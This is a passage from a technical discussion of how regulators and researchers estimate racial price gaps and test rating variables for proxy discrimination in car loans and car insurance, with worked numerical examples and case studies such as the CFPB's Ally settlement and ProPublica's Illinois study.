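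According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013), the agencies used BISG probabilities to analyze more than 800,000 loans from one year. They found that markups averaged 0.29 percentage points more for Black borrowers than for similar white borrowers, 0.20 points more for Hispanic borrowers and 0.22 points more for Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers. About 100,000 Black borrowers had markups above the average for white borrowers and would each pay, on average, over $300 in extra interest over the life of the loan. Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers with markups above that average would each pay, on average, over $200 extra.

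Ally agreed to pay $80 million in compensation and an $18 million penalty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ally to Pay $98 Million to Settle Claims By CFPB, DOJ* (2013). The agencies estimated that the markups had harmed about 235,000 borrowers. Ally did not admit the findings in the order, and American Banker reported that the company denied the allegations. Because Ally settled, no court tested the estimates.

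The most serious criticism of the race estimates came from a study by Baines and Courchane, which lenders paid for. It compared interest rates on about 190,000 mortgages with reported race, without adjusting for credit or other factors. The gap between Black and white borrowers was 0.141 percentage points using reported race and 0.264 using BISG. BISG also produced an estimate of 19,072 Black borrowers in the sample, when there were 12,022. If all the loans had been alike and an agency had calculated compensation by multiplying the number of Black borrowers by the gap, the BISG total would have been about three times the total based on reported race.

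Neighborhood differences could explain part of this result. The CFPB used each borrower's probability of belonging to a group directly in its statistical models, rather than assigning the borrower to one group. Suppose members of a group pay $500 and non-members pay $400. Customers then pay $420 on average in an area that is 20% members and $480 in one that is 80% members. A straight line through these points reaches $400 at 0% and $500 at 100%, which correctly implies a $100 gap. If everyone in the second area also pays a $30 surcharge, the average there rises to $510 and the line implies a $150 gap. With equal numbers of customers in the two areas, the true gap is only $118, because some members live in the first area and some non-members pay the surcharge.

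Mortgage data cannot show how large the error was for Ally. Baines and Courchane located borrowers by census tract, while the CFPB used smaller areas when it could. CFPB staff also argued in draft talking points that non-mortgage borrowers might resemble the general population more than mortgage applicants do, which would reduce the overcount. *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy* (2015), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, called this argument disingenuous because the CFPB had itself used mortgage data to promote BISG. But mortgage data can show that BISG is better than a surname or an address alone without showing how large its errors would be for car loans.

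The House staff also publicized an internal CFPB memo in which an unnamed lender reported that BISG had identified only about 19 of every 100 Black applicants in its mortgage data. This weakens the Ally estimates less than it might seem to, because the agencies could estimate an average gap without identifying individual borrowers. Identification matters more when an agency decides whom to pay, and Baines and Courchane recommended that recipients certify that they belong to the group.

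Better data on race would not have settled the whole dispute, because Ally and the agencies also disagreed about which other variables to consider. Ally had proposed some that might explain the markups, but the agencies rejected them for lack of evidence that those variables reflected legitimate business needs. According to the House staff, in a later investigation of three other lenders, the gaps for Black and Hispanic borrowers fell by about half after the CFPB's consultant controlled for credit tier, loan term and whether the car was new.

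The House staff gave another example with two dealers. The first charges everyone a 2.5-point markup, and 80 of its 100 customers are Hispanic. The second charges no markup, and 20 of its 100 customers are Hispanic. Across both dealers, Hispanic customers pay an average markup of 2 points and white customers pay 0.5 points. The gap comes from differences between the dealers, since each charges all its own customers the same markup. The first dealer also sells its cars for less, so the markup is a poor measure of the total price.

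The CFPB reached similar settlements with Honda, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota in 2015 and 2016. Congress revoked the agency's guidance on dealer markups in 2018. Another case like Ally's is unlikely for now, because the CFPB's current position is that ECOA does not allow claims based on effects.

### Correcting the estimates

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) introduces a correction called BIRDiE that compares people with different surnames in the same area. In the area with the $30 surcharge, suppose customers with one surname are 80% members of the group and pay $510 on average, while those with another surname are 20% members and pay $450. Both averages include the surcharge, so it cancels out. Dividing the $60 price difference by the 0.6 difference in membership gives the correct gap within the area, $100. BIRDiE applies a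 more sophisticated version of this comparison to many surnames and areas, then combines the results. The combined gap can still include the effect of where members live.

BIRDiE assumes that among people of the same race, in the same area and with the same other recorded characteristics, surname has no further connection with the price. Discrimination based on names would violate this assumption, as McCartan and colleagues acknowledge. A pricing model that ignores surnames could violate it too. For example, two surnames may both indicate that a customer is Asian but belong to communities with different average incomes, and income affects credit history and therefore price.

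In a test on North Carolina voters, McCartan and colleagues reduced the error in estimated racial differences by up to 84% compared with BISG alone. But they were estimating differences in party registration, so the improvement for prices could be smaller.

*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) considers the simpler option of using surnames without addresses when location distorts the estimate. The result is less precise, especially for comparisons between Black and white customers. In the CFPB's sample, the correlation between the surname estimate and reported race was 0.81 for Asian applicants but 0.40 for Black applicants.

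An auditor can also compare average prices across areas with different racial makeup, which avoids estimating any individual's race. This works well when the dispute is about a territorial rating variable, since the company itself sets prices by area. It works poorly for credit history or shopping behavior because it misses differences between neighbors. An area-wide surcharge can also distort the comparison, just as it distorts results from Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

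### Asking customers or linking records

Where the law allows it, a company could ask customers to report their race. Some would refuse, and if the members who paid the most were the least willing to answer, the results would understate the gap. But even a modest survey could improve an estimate based on BISG. In the first price example, the company might find that 75% of the customers labeled as members actually are members, as are 10% of those labeled as nonmembers. Dividing the measured $65 gap by the difference, 0.65, gives the true gap of $100. This simple correction would fail if mislabeled customers paid unusual prices, which the company could also check with the survey.

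Another option is to have a trusted third party link the insurer's prices to records of self-reported race and return only group averages. The insurer would never see any customer's race, so it could not use that information to set prices. Xin and colleagues note that a British government body has promoted such intermediaries, and they consider this approach more reliable in many cases than estimating race from names and addresses.

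The third party would still need a source of self-reported race. Their own study used voter records, but only some states record race at registration, and the records omit unregistered people. A government agency with broader data could do the matching, but it would need legal authority, and customers might object. Matching is probably most practical for a regulator that can require insurers to submit prices and can arrange the matching itself.

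## Measuring the price gap

An auditor who knows every customer's race still has to decide which price to use, which customers to compare, which differences between them to adjust for, and how large a gap is too large. Reasonable people make these choices differently, and the same data can support either side depending on the choices made.

### Quotes, premiums and claims

Washington, D.C.'s insurance regulator found that Black drivers paid 1.46 times as much as white drivers for car insurance on average (DISB, 2024). The full report, *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, gives average annual premiums of $1,031 for Black drivers and $705 for white drivers, a gap of $326. These figures cover policies with one driver and one car, mostly from 2019 to 2021, and use race estimated with BIFSG.

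Among the policies for which DISB could match premiums to claims, Black drivers paid less relative to their claims than white drivers did. Their premiums were $314 higher, but their claims cost $355 more. Insurers paid out 60 cents in claims for each dollar of Black drivers' premiums and 36 cents for each dollar of white drivers'.

The ratio of claims to premiums can exaggerate the difference, because some expenses are the same for every policy. A group with low premiums will have a low ratio even if it pays no extra markup. Subtracting claims from premiums leaves $413 for Black drivers and $453 for white drivers, a much smaller difference in the same direction.

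Each side chose the measure that supported its position. In *Landmark Washington Report on Unintentional Bias Finds Racial Premium Gap* (2024), the Consumer Federation of America emphasized the 46% difference in premiums and called for changes to prevent unfairness. NAMIC, the insurers' trade group, replied that the study did not support the idea that protected classes face unfair discrimination.

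In a disparate-impact case, the premium is the better starting point because it is what the customer pays. Claims matter at the justification step, where the insurer usually has the burden of proof. If plaintiffs first had to show a gap relative to claims, they would have to disprove the insurer's defense before the insurer had offered it. A commissioner who applies the older cost standard, however, has good reason to start with claims.

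Comparing whole groups' claims can also hide errors that cancel out, as when an insurer overcharges a group's safest members and undercharges its riskiest. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes a more precise measure, by which each group's members who pay the same premium should have the same expected losses on average.

No insurer can satisfy every measure when groups differ in cost, because equal premiums then mean unequal markups. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*, Huang made this point at a workshop and said that insurers and regulators have to choose between measures.

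Outside researchers usually use quotes because they can request a price for the same imaginary driver everywhere. But quotes leave out the effects of shopping around. In DISB's data, customers bought about 13% of the policies for which they received serious quotes, and the quotes they accepted were cheaper on average. Agents gave lower quotes than other sales channels, with a smaller racial gap, but Black customers were less likely to use agents.

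DISB also combined the policies of all insurers. A gap can appear in the combined data even if no insurer has one among its own customers, as in the earlier example of the two car dealers. Combining the policies made sense for a regulator interested in the whole market, but a plaintiff suing one insurer needs to measure the gap among that insurer's customers.

### Raw and conditional gaps

The raw price gap is the difference between two groups' average prices, without adjustment. The Markup's *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan* (2024) took this approach. It found that Black residents were concentrated in the parts of Michigan with the most expensive car insurance, but did not examine whether insurers' losses explained the prices.

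The conditional price gap is what remains after allowing for chosen factors. Auditors commonly estimate it with a regression such as:

> log P = a + bA + cX

Here P is the price, A is 1 for members of the protected class and 0 for everyone else, and X is a factor that the auditor considers legitimate, such as past accidents. If there are several such factors, each has its own coefficient. The coefficient b measures how much more members pay than non-members with the same X, and e^b − 1 converts it to a percentage. If b is 0.10, members pay about 10.5% more, or $84 on an $800 premium. Dropping X from the equation gives the raw percentage gap. The logarithm suits insurance because insurers usually calculate premiums by multiplying rating factors together.

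### Why the controls decide the result

Suppose an insurer charges $600 a year to customers with a certain mark on their record and $500 to everyone else. Half of its Black customers and a fifth of its white customers have the mark, so Black customers pay $550 on average and white customers pay $520, a raw gap of $30. If an auditor controls for the mark, the gap disappears, because customers with the same record pay the same price.

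If the mark is a recent at-fault accident, most people would accept that there is no gap, and an auditor without accident records would be wrong to report $30, an error called omitted-variable bias. But if the mark is a poor credit history and the plaintiff is challenging the use of credit history, controlling for it removes the effect in dispute, which is called included-variable bias. The prices are identical in both cases, so the auditor cannot decide which result to report by running a statistical test on them.

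*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) uses an argument about *Griggs* by the law professor Ian Ayres to illustrate the second problem. A regression of Duke Power's decisions on race would probably have shown a smaller gap after controlling for high school diplomas. That would not have helped the company, because the workers were challenging the diploma rule.

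Included-variable bias is especially serious for automated prices. A formula that does not use race gives the same price to everyone with the same values for its rating variables, so correctly controlling for all of them always reduces the gap to zero. DISB acknowledged that it could fully explain any premium by applying the insurer's rating plan.

DISB therefore limited its controls to "allowed factors." It allowed a factor if its connection with losses had a rational explanation, as with driving record, or if it was unlikely to be strongly correlated with race, as with gender. Controlling for the second kind of factor can barely change the racial gap. The gap fell from about $325 to $295 after DISB controlled for four factors, including age and driving record, and to $271 with a longer list that included marital status and coverage limits. DISB had not collected data on credit scores or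 homeownership discounts, so the $271 includes any effect they had.

Jung and colleagues propose controlling only for each person's estimated risk. Suppose two drivers both have expected claims of $600, one because of poor credit and the other because of a long commute. If the insurer charges the first driver $800 and the second $700, and poor credit is more common among Black drivers, a racial price gap will remain after controlling for risk. Credit history can therefore explain a price difference only to the extent that it predicts claims. The researchers tested the method on 2.2 million police stops in New York. Racial gaps in searches were much larger after controlling for the estimated chance that someone was carrying a weapon than after controlling for all the recorded variables.

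This approach is better than controlling for everything, but it needs claims data. It also settles part of the legal dispute in the insurer's favor. The risk estimate can include race itself, so if members of a group cost more to insure for some unrecorded reason, the method treats the whole difference as legitimate.

### ProPublica's study of Illinois

The most widely used public data on racial gaps in car insurance come from a 2017 investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and Consumer Reports. They asked regulators in every state and Washington, D.C. for claims data by ZIP code, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas provided any. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* explains the method.

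The journalists bought quotes from a commercial data provider. Their main analysis used a single profile, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit and no accidents or violations who drove a 2016 Toyota Camry. They measured each ZIP code's risk by dividing all insurers' liability payouts there by the number of insured cars. In Illinois, they classified a ZIP code as minority if more than half its residents were minorities. They then fitted separate curves relating premiums to risk in minority and other ZIP codes, and compared the average premiums the curves predicted for areas with high losses.

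ProPublica found that 33 of 34 Illinois insurers charged at least 10% more on average in minority ZIP codes than in other areas with similar risk. The same was true of 9 of 18 insurers in Texas and 8 of 21 in California. The figures are not directly comparable across states, because ProPublica used a cutoff of 66% minority residents in Texas, and California's official "underserved" areas must also have below-median incomes.

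ProPublica analyzed Chicago separately because a 1972 Illinois law requires each insurer to charge the same price for bodily injury coverage throughout the city. The gaps there were generally much smaller. State Farm's gap was 19% in the main Illinois analysis and about zero in Chicago. Eight companies, however, had gaps above 10% there.

### The industry's objection

James Lynch, then chief actuary at the industry-backed Insurance Information Institute, objected in *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017) that the journalists had compared the losses of all drivers in an area with the price for one driver. In his example, drivers cost $200 to insure if they drive 10,000 miles a year and $100 if they drive 5,000. Everyone in one ZIP code drives the longer distance, and everyone in a second, mostly minority ZIP code drives the shorter one.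 An insurer that charges a high-mileage driver $200 in both ZIP codes treats everyone the same, but its price equals the average loss in the first and is twice the average loss in the second.

ProPublica and Consumer Reports replied that they had compared premiums in minority areas with those in other areas with similar accident costs. They also noted that insurers criticized them for not using company-specific losses but did not publish those losses, according to Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017).

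The reply answers Lynch's example, but a modified version of the objection still holds. Suppose residents of a minority ZIP code drive 5,000 miles a year with losses of 2 cents a mile, while residents of a white ZIP code drive 10,000 miles with losses of 1 cent a mile. Average losses are $100 in both areas, so ProPublica's method would treat them as equally risky. But for someone who drives 10,000 miles, expected losses would be $200 in the minority area and $100 in the white one. ProPublica got similar results with all 44 driver profiles in its data, but the problem remains because each test still compares the premium for a fixed driver with the average losses of the area's residents.

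If drivers in minority areas have worse driving records on average, ProPublica's method would instead understate the gap. Part of those areas' losses would come from the records and not from the location, so a teacher with a clean record should pay less there than in a white area with the same average losses. The objection makes the size of the gap uncertain but does not show that it is zero.

ProPublica used one filing to check its results against an insurer's own losses. Nationwide's losses in California had a correlation of only 0.43 with the state's figures, which supports Lynch's point that companies differ. But when ProPublica used the company's losses to analyze a Nationwide subsidiary, the gap rose from 14% to 21%.

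Regulators in California and Illinois also criticized the study, according to Insurance Journal's *ProPublica Report Alleges Auto Insurers Overcharge Minorities* (2017). *Rating Automobile Insurance* (Lynch, 2021) presents figures from an insurers' trade group that appear to be claims as a share of premiums. In Chicago, they were 55.0% in minority neighborhoods and 53.8% in other neighborhoods. In the rest of Illinois, they were 57.2% and 58.5%, respectively. If insurers were charging minority neighborhoods 10% too much overall, the ratio there should be about 5 points lower. These figures are good evidence against overcharging on that scale, but they cover all drivers. An insurer could still overcharge careful drivers with excellent credit in minority areas if it undercharged other people there.

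### Huang and Hooker's results

In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Fei Huang and Giles Hooker reanalyzed ProPublica's quotes from 34 Illinois insurers in 923 ZIP codes, 104 of them with mostly minority residents. The average quote was $482 in the minority ZIP codes and $356 in the others, a raw gap of about 35%. Average losses were only about 12% higher in the minority areas.

Huang and Hooker ran the regression above separately for each insurer, controlling for the logarithm of the area's losses and whether the ZIP code was in Chicago. The conditional gap was positive for every insurer and ranged from 9% to 43%. State Farm's coefficient b was 0.222, a gap of about 25%. They converted the percentages to dollars using the average quote across all insurers, $370, which gives gaps of $34 to $158 a year. An insurer with below-average prices would have a smaller dollar gap than this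 conversion gives.

The study confirms ProPublica's main finding but is not independent evidence for it. It uses the same quotes and losses, which date from 2012–2014, so Lynch's objection applies to it too. The 34 insurers belong to only 15 corporate groups, and some sister companies have almost identical results. The study also uses just two controls, so it omits many factors that might justify differences between territories. Huang has stressed that the analysis illustrates a method and does not support conclusions about any particular insurer.

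Because the study uses a single profile, an imaginary teacher with the same credit, job and driving record everywhere, only location can change the price. The study therefore measures the effect of territorial pricing and misses any gap caused by credit scores. DISB's study is nearly the reverse. It found a gap in Washington, D.C., even though insurers there are not allowed to set prices by territory.

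### Why ordinary standard errors are wrong

An estimate of the gap needs a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. The usual formula assumes that each price equals the regression's prediction plus random noise, and that the noise is equally large for everyone. But an automated system gives the same profile the same price every time, so the difference between the actual price and the prediction comes from parts of the tariff that the simple regression leaves out, such as territories, rather than from random noise. That difference may be larger for one group than for another.

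The auditor's uncertainty comes from which profiles happen to be in the sample. Without controls, the correct standard error for a gap between two groups is approximately:

> √(s₁² ÷ n₁ + s₀² ÷ n₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the groups, and s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of prices within each. The usual formula uses a single standard deviation for both groups. Suppose prices have a standard deviation of $150 across 104 minority ZIP codes and $90 across 819 others. The correct standard error is about $15, but the usual formula gives about $10. If the two standard deviations were swapped, the correct standard error would be about $10 and the usual formula would give about $15.

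When they included controls, Huang and Hooker used a more general correction called a sandwich estimator. The corrected standard errors ranged from 31% smaller to 78% larger than the usual ones, and differed by more than 15% for 14 insurers. The correction did not change any conclusions about the price gap, since all 34 gaps were statistically significant either way. It matters much more for the paper's test of proxy variables.

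Even the corrected standard errors are probably too small here, because they treat ZIP codes as independent when neighboring areas often share a pricing territory. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *B-Fair*, found strong geographic clustering of both premiums and minority population in the Chicago data. They estimated the Chicago gap at $32 or $59, depending on how they treated uncertainty about each area's racial makeup. Their interval for the higher estimate, $56 to $62, excludes the lower one and does not account for uncertainty about which method to use.

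### Pass, fail or insufficient information

An ordinary significance test checks whether a price gap is distinguishable from zero. It is a poor test of whether the gap is acceptable, because the result depends heavily on the number of customers. Suppose the average premium is $400, prices in each group have a standard deviation of $150, and a regulator will tolerate a gap of up to $20 in either direction.

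A significance test would flag a large insurer with 100,000 customers in each group and a gap of $2 a year. The standard error is only $0.67, so the gap is highly significant, though hardly anyone would care about that amount. The test would not flag a small insurer with 200 customers in each group and a gap of $25, because the standard error is $15 and the gap is not significant at the 5% level.

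Huang and Hooker instead use equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to check that two versions of a medicine work alike. The auditor sets the tolerance before looking at the data, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap:

- The insurer passes if the whole interval is within the tolerance.
- It fails if the whole interval is outside the tolerance.
- If the interval crosses the limit, there is insufficient information, and the auditor should collect more data.

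The large insurer's interval is about $1 to $3, so that insurer passes. The small insurer's is about $0 to $50, so there isn't enough information to tell whether it passes.

### How large a gap is too large?

Huang and Hooker applied two tolerances to the Illinois insurers. The first was the four-fifths ratio from employment law, under which a hiring rate below 80% of another group's is a sign of adverse impact. For prices, this allows one group to pay up to 25% more. The second was a gap of 5% of the average premium, or $18.51, which they took from Colorado's draft test for life insurers. An insurer had to meet both to pass, and all 34 failed.

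The 5% tolerance decided every case. Judging by the confidence intervals in the study, the four-fifths ratio alone would have passed half the insurers:

| Insurer | Conditional gap (90% interval) | Statistically significant? | Four-fifths ratio | 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrison | 9% (8–11%) | Yes | Pass | Fail |
| State Farm Mutual | 25% (23–27%) | Yes | Insufficient information | Fail |
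| Metropolitan Property & Casualty | 43% (37–49%) | Yes | Fail | Fail |
| All 34 insurers | 9–43% | 34 yes | 17 pass, 8 insufficient information, 9 fail | 34 fail |

The four-fifths ratio is too lenient for prices. A 20% surcharge on compulsory insurance is a serious yearly cost to a household. The 5% tolerance is more sensible, but it requires good controls. In the Illinois data, the mismatch between area losses and the cost of insuring one careful driver could plausibly create a 5% gap by itself. The 43% gap is much harder to explain this way than the 9% gap.

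Neither number comes from an analysis of how much harm a price gap causes, and Huang and Hooker list such an analysis as future work. DISB set no threshold. It suggested that a future rule could require action from insurers whose gaps are above the local median, or set a limit that tightens each year. A median rule would always flag about half the insurers, however small their gaps became.

### Who bears the burden when data are thin

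Under a significance test, an insurer with little data benefits from the uncertainty, because nobody can prove its gap is real. Equivalence testing reverses this, because the insurer does not pass until the data show that its gap is tolerable. Huang and Hooker argue that this is appropriate because the insurer controls the pricing system. The insurer also has the data, and under a significance test it would have a reason to collect as little as possible.

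The argument is convincing for audits that a regulator requires, but less so for lawsuits, where the plaintiff must prove a disparity and cannot do so with an inconclusive result.

Putting the burden on the company can also be unfair to small insurers. With 200 customers in each group, the interval in the example extends almost $25 on either side of the estimate, so the insurer could not pass a $20 tolerance even if its measured gap were zero. By Huang and Hooker's sample-size formula, an insurer would need about 2,800 customers in each group for an 80% chance of passing if its true gap were $10, and about 11,000 if it were $15.

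A small insurer could combine several years of data or run its formula on extra profiles, since producing another quote costs almost nothing. But the gap depends on the mix of profiles, so the regulator should specify the mix, the controls and the tolerance in advance. Otherwise an insurer could try several combinations and report the one that passes.

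## Deciding whether a rating variable is a proxy

A price gap shows that one group pays more than another, but not which variables cause the gap or why those variables predict cost. In the earlier examples, the three clues were proxies because they predicted cost only by indicating group membership, while age was not a proxy. Credit history and territory are harder to classify because they may predict claims partly by tracking race and partly independently of it. Whether that makes them proxies depends on how "proxy" is defined.

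### Four definitions of proxy discrimination

Under the narrowest definition, a company commits proxy discrimination only if it intentionally uses a neutral variable as a stand-in for a protected trait. Chibanda reports that the National Council of Insurance Legislators, a group of state lawmakers, required intent in an April 2021 draft definition. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), the main trade group for home, car and business insurers, also requires intent. The CFPB takes a similar position for credit in its 2026 commentary on Regulation B.

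The Supreme Court's decision in *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993) illustrates why intent matters. A company had fired an employee whose pension was close to vesting. The Court held that years of service and age are distinct, even though they are correlated, so a decision based on one is not automatically a decision based on the other. But Prince and Schwarcz (2020) point out in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that the Court said the case would be different if an employer targeted people with a certain pension status because it assumed they were older.

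APCIA takes its definition from another case, *McWright v. Alexander*, whose example is discrimination against people with gray hair as a proxy for age. Chibanda reads that definition as clearly requiring intent. I think that is less clear, because the definition depends on how closely the neutral criterion fits the group, and a pricing model could find a very close fit without anyone intending it.

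A much broader definition covers any variable that correlates with a protected trait and leaves the protected group worse off. In June 2020 the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, treated proxy discrimination as equivalent to disparate impact. The problem is that this makes age a proxy for race wherever a minority group is younger than average, and leaves no separate term for what makes the three clues objectionable.

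Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as a practice that disproportionately harms a protected class and is useful to the company at least partly because it does so. The definition does not require intent. Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a car insurer whose model uses customers' purchases at a men's clothing store. The purchases may predict claims, but only because they reveal the customer's sex.

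Their longer example shows that a variable can be a proxy for one trait but not for another that it also tracks. A life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for inherited BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Members are more likely than other people to have a family history of these cancers. If the model also included each applicant's genetic risk, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so it is a proxy for genetic information. Black applicants also pay more, but membership would predict claims just as well in a model that controlled for race, assuming that factors such as income and access to health care explain any racial difference in life expectancy. The harm to Black applicants is therefore a disparate impact but not proxy discrimination by race.

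The last definition uses the same control test but requires a variable to lose more of its influence before it counts as a proxy. In 2021 comments to the NAIC, the Center for Economic Justice illustrated a revised definition with a variable that predicted risk until race was added to the model, and then lost its predictive power. If a proxy must lose all its influence, a variable that loses a quarter is not a proxy, though it would be under Prince and Schwarcz's "at least in part" standard.

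### How the definitions classify a credit score

A credit score is a proxy for race under the definition that requires intent only if the insurer chose it because of race. It is also a proxy under the definition based on harmful correlation, because white and Black consumers have different median scores. Applying the other two definitions requires data that link claims to race. The main U.S. source is the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 2007 report to Congress on credit-based insurance scores.

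The FTC used data from five companies on car insurance policies from 2000 and 2001. Adding credit scores to a model of claims raised average predicted risk by 10% for Black drivers and 4.2% for Hispanic drivers, and lowered it by 1.6% for white drivers and 4.9% for Asian drivers. The FTC then looked for a proxy effect in three ways, which Chibanda describes.

It first checked whether scores predicted claims within each racial, ethnic and income group. In each group, drivers with better scores had lower predicted risk than those with worse scores. A variable that only stood in for race could not distinguish levels of risk among people of the same race.

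It also checked whether the groups differed in risk, since otherwise a score would have no difference to reflect. The results were mixed. Asian drivers, for example, had higher property damage claims, but their scores were distributed much like everyone else's, so the scores were not a proxy for being Asian.

Finally, the FTC controlled for race, ethnicity and neighborhood income in the model. The effect of scores on predicted risk fell from 10% to 8.9% for Black drivers and from 4.2% to 3.5% for Hispanic drivers. So about a tenth of the effect on Black drivers and a sixth of the effect on Hispanic drivers came from the scores' connection with race, ethnicity or neighborhood income.

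| Definition of a proxy | Is a credit score a proxy for race? |
|---|---|
| Deliberate substitute for the trait | No, unless the insurer chose it because of race |
| Correlates with the trait and causes harm | Yes |
| Predicts at least partly because of the trait | Yes, for a small part of its effect |
| Loses its influence once the trait is controlled for | No |

The FTC's data are about 25 years old, and modern tariffs contain many variables that its models lacked, so the exact shares may have changed. But scores predict claims within racial groups, which is strong evidence that they are not merely a stand-in for race. That finding doesn't help a Black driver with a poor score, since most of the disparity remained after the controls. Someone who objects to that disparity has to argue about justification and alternatives, because the proxy argument applies to only a small part of it.

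Prince and Schwarcz also cite a 2017 study by Schwarcz and two colleagues, which found that one insurer's credit scores did not act as a proxy for income.

### A worked example with urban and rural drivers

Suppose half of an insurer's drivers are urban and half are rural. Group A makes up 80% of the urban drivers and 20% of the rural ones, and everyone else belongs to group B. Expected claims depend on both territory and group:

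| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Urban | $600 | $500 |
| Rural | $400 | $300 |

City driving costs $200 more in either group, and members of A cost $100 more in either territory for some reason missing from the data. The insurer does not know anyone's group, so its best prediction for an urban driver is 80% of $600 plus 20% of $500, or $580. For a rural driver, it is 20% of $400 plus 80% of $300, or $320. These are the unaware prices, leaving aside expenses and profit.

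The territory difference is $260, although moving the same driver from the country to the city adds only $200 to expected claims. The other $60 is there because an urban driver is more likely to belong to A. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, write the unaware price in a form that makes this visible:

> unaware price for x = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

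Here x is the customer's recorded characteristics, d is a group, and μ(x, d) is the expected cost of a customer in group d with characteristics x. P(d | x) is the probability that a customer with characteristics x belongs to group d. An accurate model uses this probability implicitly, as in the example with the three clues.

In 2022 Mathias Lindholm and three colleagues proposed a correction, the discrimination-free price. It replaces P(d | x) with a set of weights that is the same for every customer, usually each group's share of the whole portfolio:

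> discrimination-free price for x = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d)

Each group makes up half of all drivers in the example, so the urban price is the plain average of $600 and $500, and the rural price is the plain average of $400 and $300.

| | Unaware price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|
| Urban driver | $580 | $550 |
| Rural driver | $320 | $350 |
| Territory difference | $260 | $200 |
| Average for group A | $528 | $510 |
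| Average for group B | $372 | $390 |
| Gap between groups | $156 | $120 |

The correction removes the $60 proxy effect, but group A still pays $120 more than group B on average because most of its members live in the city, where driving costs more for everyone. Removing proxy discrimination therefore does not remove disparate impact. A plaintiff could still use the $120 gap at the first step of the legal test, and the insurer would have to justify pricing by territory.

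The correction is also less targeted than its name suggests, because it changes prices by territory rather than by group. Urban drivers in B save $30, as do those in A, while rural members of A pay $30 more. The insurer needs data on group membership to estimate the four expected costs, but it can then quote a price without knowing the customer's group.

In this example, the corrected prices average $450 a driver, the same as the unaware prices, because membership in A adds $100 in both territories. If urban members of A cost $700 instead of $600, the formula would give prices of $600 and $350. The average price would be $475, while average claims would be $490. The insurer would have to add $15 to every premium or choose different weights.

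*Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026) reaches the same split with a different method. It lets a characteristic affect the price through two channels, its direct effect on expected cost and what it implies about group membership, and changes one at a time. Moving from the country to the city adds $200 through the direct channel. It also raises the probability of being in A by 60 percentage points, which adds 0.6 × $100, or $60, through the proxy channel. The proxy effect would be zero if A made up the same share of both territories, or if A and B cost the same to insure.

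### The coefficient-shift test

A 2011 paper by the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor offers a simpler test, which makes the same kind of comparison as the last step of Colorado's draft. The auditor regresses claims on the suspected proxy and the other legitimate factors, first without the protected trait and then with it. If the suspected proxy's coefficient changes, the coefficient from the first regression included some of the trait's influence.

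In the example, regressing claims on territory alone gives a coefficient of $260 for living in the city. Adding group membership reduces it by $60, or 23%, to $200. This reduction is again omitted-variable bias, which equals the effect of the omitted trait ($100) multiplied by how much more common the trait is in the city than in the country (0.6), after allowing for any other factors in the regression.

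Pope and Sydnor also proposed a remedy that keeps the second regression but sets group membership to its average for everyone when calculating prices. With these numbers, the remedy gives prices of $550 and $350, the same as the discrimination-free formula.

A shift can prove different things depending on the other variables in the regression. Suppose members of A cost $100 more because they have longer commutes. If the insurer recorded mileage, that variable would explain the $100, and adding group membership would no longer change the territory coefficient. Prince and Schwarcz call a trait "indirectly predictive" when it only stands for something else that a company could measure. They expect better data to reduce proxy discrimination in such cases. The problem is harder to fix when the trait itself causes the outcome, as with genetic risk and cancer, or when nobody can measure what connects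 them. A large shift is therefore a good reason to look for the missing variable before removing the existing one.

The test also needs a threshold for how closely a variable must be linked to a protected class. Chibanda asks whether only a perfectly correlated variable should count as a proxy, or whether partial correlation is also a problem. Under Colorado's 2023 draft, any change in a coefficient counted as evidence that the variable might contribute to unfair discrimination, according to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*. The law article *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could instead cap a variable's "proxy power" and develop the caps as courts and developers learn more. A cap is the better approach, because nearly every variable in a real tariff carries a little information about race.

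Whether the auditor uses claims or prices matters even more. The example above used claims. If the auditor instead regresses the insurer's unaware prices on territory, the coefficient is again $260. Adding group membership doesn't shift it, because every urban driver pays $580 and every rural driver pays $320, whatever their group. The regression on prices therefore doesn't detect the proxy effect, even though it accounts for $60 of the difference.

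The same problem affects any audit in which the regression reproduces the tariff exactly. Colorado's draft also used approvals and premiums instead of claims. A simple regression rarely reproduces a real tariff exactly, so the coefficients would usually have moved, but that movement could have come from the imperfect fit rather than a proxy.

### Testing 34 Illinois insurers

In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker applied the coefficient-shift test to the Illinois car insurance quotes they had used to measure price gaps. They flagged an insurer if the shift was statistically significant and exceeded 10% of the original coefficient. The 10% minimum was their own judgment.

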